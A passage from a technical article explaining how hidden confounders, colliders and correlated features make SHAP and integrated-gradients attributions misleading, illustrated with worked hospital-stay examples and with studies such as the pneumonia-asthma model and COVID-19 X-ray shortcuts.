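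Collider bias can even undo the benefit of randomisation. Imagine that the hospital gives patients a randomly chosen dose $D$ of a drug that lowers marker $A$ and has no effect on the stay. It measures the marker afterwards, so that $A=U+\varepsilon_A-D$. A model that receives $A$ and $D$ learns that a high reading despite a high dose means a very ill patient. The best estimate of severity is $(A+D)/2$, and the model is

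$$f=1.5A+1.5D .$$

The attributions would assign an extra day and a half in hospital to each unit of a harmless drug. If the model left out the marker, the drug's weight would correctly be zero.

Econometricians call this problem "bad control". Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, describe it as adding a variable that moves a regression coefficient away from the effect it should represent. According to *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026), researchers often "sign the bias" informally from the direction of the missing cause's relationships with the treatment and the outcome. In the drug example, anyone who did this using simple associations would wrongly expect no bias, because dose and severity are independent until the marker enters the model.

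Attributions are a poor guide to whether a feature is a proxy or a suppressor. *Feature salience*, which questioned whether strongly credited features are informative, tested this with pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, the researchers put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify dogs. In another, they put it on half of each. The model trained on the uneven set relied on the watermark. It ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on pictures watermarked in similar proportions, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both. Yet for integrated gradients and a SHAP variant, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the credit given to the watermarked area, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45%. The researchers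 put this down to visually striking edges, which a table of blood markers does not have, so the result may not carry over fully to tabular data.

### Near-duplicate features

When two features are almost identical, the data barely determine how the credit is divided between them. For example, if both markers track severity very closely, each with a noise variance of 0.001, any two weights that add up to 3 forecast well.

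| Weights of $A$ and $B$ | Variation in stays left unexplained | Credit to $A$ and $B$ when both read 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.1% | 3 and 0 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.05% | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 6 and −3 | 0.5% | 6 and −3 |

Even the worst of these models is typically wrong by only a fifth of a day. The attributions differ in whether they show $B$ lengthening the predicted stay, shortening it or having no effect.

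Choices made in training then determine how the model splits the weight between the two markers. Many developers use regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, because $1.5^2+1.5^2$ is less than $3^2$. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for (3, 0) as for (1.5, 1.5), so the split depends on chance differences in the sample, and the model often keeps one marker and drops the other. A decision tree splits on whichever marker separates the training cases slightly better, after which the other adds little. Ordinary least squares has no penalty and can produce almost any split. If chance events add noise with variance 3 to the stays and the hospital has records of 100 patients, the gap between the two fitted weights has a standard deviation of nearly 8, so a result such as (6, −3), with a gap of 9,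 would not be unusual.

A much larger sample would stabilize the split but leave the full bias in place. With a million patients, the standard deviation of the gap falls below 0.1, and least squares would assign about 1.5 to each marker.

Many different models can describe a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all such models, in practice every model of a given type whose error is below a chosen threshold. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to bound a feature's importance when variables are missing, and illustrates the problem with credit data from the scoring company FICO. When the percentage of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, it appeared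 important for predicting default in every good model. Adding other features widened the range of its importance to include zero. Another feature, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, remained important after the additions.

Agreement across the Rashomon set is not evidence of a causal effect. In the original hospital, where the markers have noise variance 1, every nearly optimal linear model gives both markers a weight close to 1 and so credits them with the effect of severity.

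Even weak correlations between features can make rankings less accurate. Cickovic and Serafino simulated 50,000 cases with 50 features whose typical correlation was only about 0.2, fitted four kinds of model, and ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods. With independent features, the rankings almost matched the order of the coefficients that had generated the outcome. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 runs it was negative. The outcome depended only on recorded features and noise, so confounding would be an additional problem in practice. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, although they present the result as a failure to identify what drives a model. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from fitted models that divide the weight differently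 from that process, and even an accurate explanation of such a model would have scored badly.

### A missing intermediate step

Severity is a common cause of the markers and the stay. A table can also lack a step between a feature and the outcome, which is how a famous misleading pattern in medical machine learning arose. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied a newer kind of model to data on 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died, and found the same pattern.

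Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The 46 features covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not treatment.

An example with invented numbers shows how this resembles confounding and how it differs. Suppose asthma itself raises the chance of death by 5 percentage points, intensive care lowers it by 10, and asthma makes intensive care 80 points more likely. Without a column for care, a linear model gives asthma a weight of $5-0.8\times10=-3$ points. The −8 comes from the same product, $\gamma\delta$, as the bias in the markers' weights. For the markers, that product doesn't correspond to any effect of changing them, whereas asthma's −3 is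 a correct total effect as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients as they did. The danger came from the model's intended use, because a patient sent home on the basis of the −3 would lose the care that produced it and face the +5.

For this reason *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract on the same work for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, calls the pattern "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer could use the model unchanged to forecast deaths under existing care.

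The two kinds of omission also need different repairs. Recording severity would give the markers their correct weights. Recording care would change the meaning of asthma's weight from its total effect to its effect among patients who receive the same care. That weight might still be biased if the model included care without severity, because doctors also choose intensive care for patients who look very ill, which makes care a collider between asthma and severity.

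Caruana and colleagues preferred to edit the model directly, setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive. This leaves the other terms unchanged, whereas retraining without the asthma column could shift some of its credit to related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain already lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

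### A missing protected attribute

Sometimes the law requires the omission, as in the United States, where lenders may not consider an applicant's sex and a credit model should therefore not receive it as a feature. Suppose that in a lender's past data, women and men with the same recorded features repaid at different rates. A model trained without sex would shift part of that difference onto features that are distributed differently among women and men, just as the hospital's model shifts severity onto the markers. Sex would receive no credit, because an attribution method can only credit features that the model receives.

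The attributions would still be hard to interpret if the model included the protected attribute. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may use such an attribute only to remove irrelevant variation from other features, as the hospital's model uses the calibration reading. A large attribution to sex would then look like discrimination without being evidence of it.

The Apple Card is the usual example of a hidden protected attribute, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Cickovic and Serafino still cite the case as one where women appeared to receive lower limits than men with similar profiles.

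The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the allegation, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New York. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination, or of neutral-looking policies with an unlawfully unequal effect, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

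Comparing applicants with equivalent credit characteristics cannot show whether those characteristics reflect past unequal treatment. The New York State Department of Financial Services treated this as a general problem of credit scoring, writing that lawful variables such as income and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination. When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Attributions for a credit model would probably go to the same factors, whether or not they were also proxies for something the law had kept out of the data.

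## What Shapley values do with a confounded model

A Shapley calculation takes the trained model as given, so it starts from a function in which the effect of severity already sits on the two blood markers. The result then depends on the value function. Write $\bar S$ for the features outside the set $S$, which the calculation treats as unknown. The two common value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

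Suppose a patient has a high reading of $A$ and the calculation treats $B$ as unknown. The marginal version averages the prediction over the $B$ readings of all patients. The conditional version averages only over patients whose $A$ is equally high, and whose $B$ therefore tends to be high too. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional version but estimated them using the marginal version, which is much easier to compute. In their paper on *shapr*, their own software for conditional values, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report that almost all other packages compute only marginal values.

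### Marginal values and their two hidden parts

In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For the hospital's model $f=A+B$ and the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, the marginal values are 2 days for $A$ and 1 day for $B$. Neither marker affects the stay, so all three days are due to severity.

When a marker has an effect of its own, its value mixes that effect with the effect of severity. If training has converged on $E[Y\mid X=x]$, the model is the sum of two functions:

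$$f(x)=\underbrace{E[Y\mid do(X=x)]}_{\text{causal part}}+\underbrace{E[Y\mid X=x]-E[Y\mid do(X=x)]}_{\text{confounding part}}.$$

Both value functions are averages of $f$, so linearity splits each attribution in the same way:

$$\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(\text{causal part})+\phi_i(\text{confounding part}).$$

The split is exact for a model of any shape. A model trained on limited data has a third part, its fitting error, which splits off in the same way. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) value linearity because it lets an analyst explain a random forest, which is an average of many decision trees, by explaining each tree separately. The hospital can't explain its confounded model this way because nobody there has the model's two parts separately.

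For a linear model with one missing cause, the marginal value splits into $\beta_i(x_i-E[x_i])$ and $\gamma\delta_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. Take the version of the hospital in which $A$ is a protective substance that shortens the stay by half a day per unit, so that the trained model is $f=0.5A+B$. For the same patient:

| Marker | Causal part | Confounding part | Value shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
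| $A$ | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| $B$ | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The substance shortened this patient's hospital stay by a day, but the explanation shows it adding a day. The software reports only the last column, and a value of +1 there could equally be the sum of +1 and 0, or of +3 and −2.

A better value function of this kind would not help. The two matched hospitals have the same trained model and the same distribution of markers, so any attribution computed from these alone must be the same in both. Yet the marginal values of 2 and 1 are correct as causal effects in the second hospital, where the markers do lengthen the stay, and are entirely due to confounding in the first.

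### Conditional values and the marker the model never uses

Conditional values add a distortion of their own, and a model trained on marker $A$ alone isolates it. That model is $f=1.5A$, and it never receives $B$. The laboratory still measures $B$, however, so an analyst can include it in the Shapley calculation. For the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, the four coalition values are:

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
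|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $A=2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $B=1$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| $A=2$ and $B=1$ | 3 | 3 |

The two columns differ in one entry. Patients with $B=1$ have an average severity of one half, so their average reading of $A$ is also one half, and the model predicts $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ extra days for them. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the conditional values:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(3-0)+\tfrac12(3-0.75)=2.625,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(0.75-0)+\tfrac12(3-3)=0.375.$$

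The marginal Shapley values are 3 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, a marker that the model does not use. Conditional Shapley values give $B$ an eighth of the credit, because learning $B$ before $A$ gives the analyst some information about $A$.

Heskes and colleagues derived the general formula for a linear model that uses only one of two features. If the used feature has weight $\beta$ and rises on average by $\alpha$ per unit of the unused one, the unused feature's conditional Shapley value is half of $\alpha\beta$ times its distance from its mean. In one of their examples, obesity and sleep apnea share a genetic cause, and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnea alone. Obesity receives credit, although changing it would alter neither the apnea nor the prediction. Its credit would be the same if obesity did cause apnea, because conditional Shapley values depend on the correlation, not the reason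 for it.

This distortion can occur even when the model is not confounded. The causal part of the protective-substance model is $-0.5A$, which does not include $B$. Its conditional Shapley values for the same patient are −0.875 for $A$ and −0.125 for $B$, so some of the substance's benefit is attributed to a marker with no effect. Adding the confounding part gives totals of 1.375 for $A$ and 0.625 for $B$. Removing the confounding part from these totals would therefore still not recover each marker's own effect.

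Spreading credit among correlated features has advantages. When the two markers are near-duplicates, their marginal values follow however training split the weight between them. Conditional values for a patient with both readings at 1 are about 1.5 each under any split that forecasts well. Conditional values also shrink the credit given to the calibration reading, the suppressor variable in the model $f=3A-3B$. Its typical attribution falls from 3 days to about 1.1. For the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, it goes from −3 to zero, because 1 is the expected drift when $A=2$. But the near-duplicate markers still receive a total of three days' credit for an illness they do not cause.

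### The dispute over the right value function

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. Anyone can set an algorithm's inputs to any numbers, and setting one does not change the others, so the unknown inputs should keep their usual joint distribution, which is the marginal rule. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no features are always equal and the model returns the first. Conditional values give half the credit to the second, which the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against trying to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately, and cite the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

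Aas and colleagues treated the marginal calculation as a poor estimate of the conditional one. In simulations with a linear model and three features, their conditional methods all beat the standard SHAP estimate once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models and found the opposite. They repeatedly picked four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion readings and trained a model to predict one from the other three. The conditional values strayed from the correct attributions.

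The two sets of experiments don't really conflict, because each treated a different quantity as the correct answer. Aas and colleagues measured error against exact conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues measured it against the marginal value, which is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The simulations show how well software computes a chosen quantity, but they don't settle which quantity to choose.

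In the 2021 journal version, Aas and colleagues object more strongly, writing that marginal values rest on "unrealistic data instances" when features are correlated. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (Aas, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with measurements of 4,177 abalone, a kind of sea snail. The model predicts a snail's age from its length, shell weight and other strongly correlated measures of size. To explain a prediction for a snail with a very light shell, the marginal calculation combines that shell weight with lengths drawn from all the snails. Many of the resulting combinations are far from anything in the training data, where a model's predictions can be spurious.

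This is harmless for a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere, but it can matter a great deal for a flexible one. Suppose the two blood markers are near-duplicates, and two models agree when the readings are close but differ when one is high and the other low. The models would make the same prediction for every patient the hospital is likely to see, yet they could have different marginal values. In Aas and colleagues' mortgage example, which had 28 features drawn from customers' bank accounts, the same group of features raised one customer's predicted risk of default the most under their conditional method and lowered it the most under the marginal one.

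Conditional values avoid unrealistic inputs only if the analyst estimates the conditional distributions well. In the abalone study, one of the earlier conditional methods also generated snail measurements far outside the observed range, because it did not capture how tightly the measurements are linked in very small animals.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the data, and they tested both recommendations.

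They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values. This was almost inevitable, because resetting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds of default by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The experiment measured the model's prediction, not whether a changed applicant would repay.

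Chen and colleagues compared conditional and marginal Shapley values on their simulated drug response, which depended on 40 genes. When a sparse model used only a few genes from each correlated group, ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Marginal values did about as well once the researchers switched to regularisation that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. An analyst who wants credit spread over correlated features can therefore often get it by choosing a different model.

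### Body mass index in the NHANES example

Chen and colleagues showed that a feature can receive credit without being in the model. They used records of 25,535 people from 1999 to 2014 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large American health survey. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the Shapley calculation.

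Body mass index, which the model does not use, had a marginal Shapley value of zero for everyone. Its conditional values were nonzero because it is correlated with features that the model does use, and the other features became relatively less important. The conditional values of the model's four features therefore depended on whether the analyst included body mass index as a fifth, so two analysts with the same model and the same people could publish different explanations.

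Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect hidden bias. If a lender's model never receives an applicant's sex, an auditor with a separate record of it could compute its conditional Shapley value and see whether the permitted features carry information about it. They acknowledge that checking correlations would also reveal such features. A nonzero value would not show that sex had influenced the features, because a shared cause can produce the same correlation. The hospital could not use this method to find severity, because nobody recorded it.

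According to the marginal values in this example, higher blood pressure and a larger waist both lowered the predicted risk of death. This correctly describes the fitted model, but hardly any doctor would recommend raising either. One possible explanation for this pattern is unrecorded illness, which can reduce both weight and blood pressure and also shorten life. The experiment was not designed to test this, and because the model has only four features, other explanations are possible.

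### Is anything distorted if the description of the model is correct?

A defender of marginal values can reply that the attributions are correct in all of these cases. The model does add a day for each unit of $A$, the attribution shows this, and any mistake comes from reading it as a claim about patients rather than about the model.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the reader wants to know. The following table compares the attributions for the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, in the original hospital where neither marker affects the stay, with three quantities they might have in mind.

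| Quantity, in days | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the prediction if the input is reset to its average | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal value | 2 | 1 |
| Average extra stay of patients with this reading | 3 | 1.5 |
| Conditional value | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Fall in the actual stay if a drug returns the marker to its average | 0 | 0 |

The reply is right about what the model computes. The marginal values match what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the confounder doesn't affect that. But in a non-linear model, an average over many combinations of inputs can hide what matters for a particular prediction. *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a decision tree that predicts how many activities a student takes part in. Every honors student gets the same prediction, whatever the other two features are. The predictions for the remaining students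 are chosen so that, for an honors student, honors status has a Shapley value of zero while the two irrelevant features get nonzero values. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional values agree. The example is contrived and doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that correctly calculated Shapley values can still summarize a model poorly.

Conditional values are the better guide to what is associated with the outcome. If the model has converged on $E[Y\mid X]$, averaging its predictions over patients with given readings gives the average outcome for those patients, so $v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S]$. Patients with $A=2$ stay three days longer than average. Among patients with $B=1$, learning that $A=2$ raises the expected stay by another 1.5 days. The conditional value of 2.25 is the mean of these two real associations. The equality between coalition values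 and average outcomes fails when the model omits an informative feature. Under $f=1.5A$, the coalition value for $B=1$ was 0.75, although patients with that reading stay 1.5 days longer than average.

Neither kind of Shapley value correctly shows what would change the stay. The correct answer is zero for each marker, and no row of attributions is close to that. For the protective substance, the direction is also wrong. The error arose in training and the Shapley formula only passed it on, but a doctor who uses the explanation to choose a treatment is misled as much as if the formula had caused the error.

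Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional value functions agree when features are mutually independent. Independence does not remove the confounding, however. If the hospital's table contained only marker $A$, both value functions would assign it three days, and all three would still be due to severity.

### The label "interventional" and SHAP's default settings

SHAP's label for marginal values, "interventional", is easy to misread because "setting $A$ to 2" has two possible meanings. For the two-marker model, measured from the average stay, they give

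$$E[\text{prediction}\mid do(\text{input }A=2)]=2,\qquad E[\text{stay}\mid do(\text{marker }A=2)]=0 .$$

Marginal Shapley values use only the first kind of intervention. Heskes and colleagues call Shapley values "causal" only if they account for how the features affect one another in the real world, which requires a causal graph.

SHAP's documentation does little to prevent the misreading. The page for TreeExplainer, which handles tree-based models, says that the "interventional" setting handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. It doesn't mention that the rules apply to the program's inputs. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the setting more plainly, saying that it perturbs features without regard to their joint distribution.

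SHAP's default for tree models is now "auto", introduced in version 0.47. If the user supplies a background dataset, "auto" computes marginal values, drawing the unknown features from that dataset. The documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases. Without a background dataset, "auto" uses "tree_path_dependent", which follows both branches whenever a tree splits on an unknown feature and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way.

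Jullum and colleagues say the path-dependent setting is meant to approximate conditional values but is often severely biased. In one of Aas and colleagues' simulations with ten correlated features, the setting's average error against exact conditional values was 1.181, almost the same as the ordinary marginal estimate's 1.182, while their best method had an error of 0.199. One reason, which the single-marker hospital model shows, is that a tree model trained on $A$ alone never splits on $B$. The path-dependent setting therefore gives $B$ a value of zero, whereas the exact conditional value of $B$ would be about 0.375.

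Readers who know only that a study "used SHAP" on a tree model cannot tell which type of attribution it reports, because the type depends on whether one optional argument was supplied. Neither choice removes the part of the attribution that comes from confounding.

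## What integrated gradients does with a confounded model

Integrated gradients has no unknown features to fill in, so the dispute over value functions does not arise. The analyst chooses a baseline instead.

In a linear model, integrated gradients from an average baseline equals the marginal Shapley value. For $f=A+B$ and the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$, it therefore again gives 2 days to $A$ and 1 day to $B$, although severity accounts for all three days.

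Changing the baseline changes the attributions but does not remove the bias. If the baseline is an unusually healthy patient with both markers at −1, the attributions become 3 and 2. When $A$ is a protective substance, its weight is +0.5 but its true effect is −0.5 days per unit. Its attribution therefore has the wrong sign for every baseline value of $A$ except the patient's own reading, where it is zero.

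That zero can also mislead. In images, dark pixels get no credit against a black baseline, which *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls baseline blindness. In the hospital, $B$ gets no credit for a patient with $A=2$ and an average reading of $B=0$. Yet that reading is informative, because patients with $A=2$ stay three extra days, and those who also have $B=0$ stay only two.

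### A causal statement about the network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that integrated gradients does have a clear causal meaning. The slope at a point $z$ on the line from the baseline to the input is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{f(z+\epsilon e_i)-f(z)}{\epsilon},$$

where $z+\epsilon e_i$ is the same input with feature $i$ raised by $\epsilon$. The numerator is the change in the output when someone raises one input and leaves the others alone, which is a causal effect in the ordinary sense. Integrated gradients averages these small effects along the line and multiplies by the distance travelled.

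Integrated gradients attributes to each feature an effect on the network's output. A network is a closed system, and an experimenter can observe and set every part of it, so, as Geiger and colleagues note, the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. Severity shaped the weights during training, but it does not directly affect what the trained network computes.

Even as a description of the network, one number per feature is incomplete. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One internal unit sums the first two numbers and another sums the last two. Both units receive an attribution of 7, although they sum different inputs.

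### A marker that multiplies the illness

Suppose now that marker $A$ does affect the stay, by an amount that depends on how ill the patient is:

$$Y=c+A\,U .$$

Raising $A$ by one unit lengthens the stay by $U$ days. That is a longer stay for patients who are more ill than average and a shorter one for the rest, whose $U$ is negative. Marker $B$ has no effect. Since the best estimate of severity is still $(A+B)/3$, the fitted model, in days above $c$, is

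$$f=\frac{A(A+B)}{3}.$$

From a baseline of zero, the line to the patient with $A=2$ and $B=1$ runs through the points $(2\alpha,\alpha)$. The slopes there are $(2A+B)/3=5\alpha/3$ for $A$ and $A/3=2\alpha/3$ for $B$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_A=2\int_0^1\frac{5\alpha}{3}\,d\alpha=\frac53,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_B=1\int_0^1\frac{2\alpha}{3}\,d\alpha=\frac13 .$$

| Quantity, in days | $A$ | $B$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
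| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 5/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Marginal Shapley value against the population | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Average effect on the stay of setting the marker to its reading instead of zero | 0 | 0 | – |

The last row is zero for $A$ because an intervention breaks the link between the marker and the illness. The average stay is then $c+a\,E[U]=c$ for any chosen level $a$.

This zero is an average of positive and negative effects across all patients. Patients with readings of 2 and 1 have an average severity of 1, so a drug that returned $A$ to zero in only those patients would shorten their stays by two days on average. The attribution of 5/3 to $A$ is therefore close to the effect of treating patients like this one, but far from the effect of treating everyone. Any credit given to $B$ is wrong in both cases.

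The two attribution methods disagree here only because integrated gradients starts from the prediction at zero, which is 0, while Shapley values start from the average prediction, which is 1. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) lists functions for which the two methods agree when they use the same baseline, including sums of one-feature functions and products in which no feature is raised above the first power. The hospital's model is the sum of $A^2/3$ and $AB/3$, so Shapley values from the zero baseline are also 5/3 and 1/3.

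The function $A^2B$ is not on that list. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ on the line from zero to the input $(1,1)$, its slopes in $A$ and $B$ are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$, so integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $A$ and 1/3 to $B$. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, as with the gloves, because the product stays at zero until both features have changed from 0 to 1.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that integrated gradients always divides such a product in proportion to the powers, and calls the result "much more equitable" for $x_1^{100}x_2$, where $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit. The claim that this is fairer is less persuasive when a missing cause has produced the powers. If the stay were $c+ABU$, the two markers would have identical roles, but the fitted model would be $AB(A+B)/3$, which contains both $A^2B$ and $AB^2$. For the patient with readings of 2 and 1, Shapley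 values from zero are 1 and 1, while integrated gradients gives 10/9 and 8/9. The squares cause this difference, and they are in the model only because each marker is also a proxy for $U$.

### Inputs that never occur

A hidden cause can also leave parts of the input space empty. Suppose illness is either mild or severe, and both markers are close to 0 in mild cases and close to 4 in severe ones. Severe illness adds six days, and the markers themselves have no effect. No patient has intermediate readings, or one high reading and one low.

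Any model that returns 0 near $(0,0)$ and 6 near $(4,4)$ makes perfect forecasts. Its output between these two regions depends on the type of model and chance details of training. The table shows the integrated gradients for a severe case, with a mild case as the baseline, under three such models.

| What the prediction rises with in the gap | Credit to $A$ | Credit to $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 6 | 0 |
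| $B$ only | 0 | 6 |
| The average of $A$ and $B$ | 3 | 3 |

All of the credit comes from the part of the line where there are no patients. Marginal Shapley values have the same problem because they evaluate the model at $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, where there are also no patients. This is less of a problem at the original hospital, because the readings there form a single oval cloud and a line from the average to an ordinary patient stays inside it.

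This problem occurs in genetic data, where a person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant and ancestry makes variants correlated. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that the straight line from baseline to input passes through combinations with no empirical support. Rounding each variant to a whole number of copies does not solve this, because the resulting combination may still be one that nobody in the data carries. Averaging over baselines taken from real people makes the ends of the lines realistic, but not necessarily the points between them.

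Several variants of the method therefore replace the straight path with a different one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes some that steer around unstable slopes and others that follow a learned model of where the data lie, and Michiels and colleagues route the path along a causal graph of the features. The attributions add up to the same total on every path, so completeness can't be used to choose among them. Some variants also lose other guarantees. Sarpong and Commey note that Guided Integrated Gradients, which adapts its route to the model's slopes, no longer ensures that interchangeable features get equal credit. When the patients form two separate groups, no path from one group to the other can avoid the gap between them.

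*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* questions how much curving the integration path accomplishes. It separates the choice of baseline from the path's departure from a straight line, and proves that the path is straight when baselines are matched to inputs by exact quadratic optimal transport, one standard method. In that case, only the choice of baseline remains in question.

The line from baseline to input can also make attributions less reliable in ordinary image classifiers. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,500 photographs. In one widely used network, the output made 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the line, on average. The rest of the line added only a tenth of the rise, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in total magnitude, ignoring sign. Positive and negative attributions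 cancelled in the sum, so checking completeness would not have revealed the problem. Keeping only the steep part of the line produced a pixel ranking that better predicted which deletions would change the output.

### Chest X-rays and where they came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took their positive and negative images from different collections. In those cases, the source of an image completely determined its label and also left traces in the image, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right. The source was therefore a common cause of the label and these traces, but the networks received only the pixels.

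DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They took 408 positive images from journal figures and websites, and negatives from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. A second network, trained on positives and negatives from the same Spanish region, also did poorly on images from outside its own dataset.

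To find out what the network used, they applied Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case the COVID-negative training images. (In the $A(A+B)/3$ example, using all patients as baselines would give 5/6 and 1/6, the marginal Shapley values.) The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters, the corners of the image and the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images.

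To check, DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in the predicted log odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's letters | −5.63 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's letters | +13.85 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 |

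A change of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. These are single examples, but each change was far larger than random patches would produce.

The attributions correctly showed that the network relied on the letters, which were associated with the label in the training data. The maps were useful here because a radiologist can see at once that a letter doesn't cause infection and is a stand-in for something else. A blood marker that carries the effect of unrecorded severity looks like a plausible cause, so the same kind of map would raise no suspicion.

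DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so external testing could miss a shortcut that relied on either. Among other things, they advised having every institution contribute both positive and negative cases, according to a Physics World article on the published study. Some later evidence supports careful collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

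Chest X-rays in public collections still carry traces of their source. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that identified which large public collection an X-ray came from with near-perfect accuracy, even though they had restricted the images to a single view. They also trained seven kinds of network to detect diseases. One, trained on Spanish images, ranked a random positive image above a random negative one 94% of the time on images from the same source, but only 65% of the time on images from Stanford. Differences in patients and labelling probably explain part of that drop.

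Attribution maps that expose a shortcut across a whole dataset may still be little help in deciding which patient's result to distrust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks. They used Grad-CAM throughout, and SHAP and another method on up to 500 images from each of three sites, but did not test integrated gradients. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a network is more likely to be correct when it relies on that region. In an error detector calibrated at the training hospital, adding this measure to the network's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibrating the detector at each site improved detection of missed findings by up to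 0.052 but did not help to detect false alarms. For one network, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital and fewer in Vietnam.

### What attributions can reveal about the model

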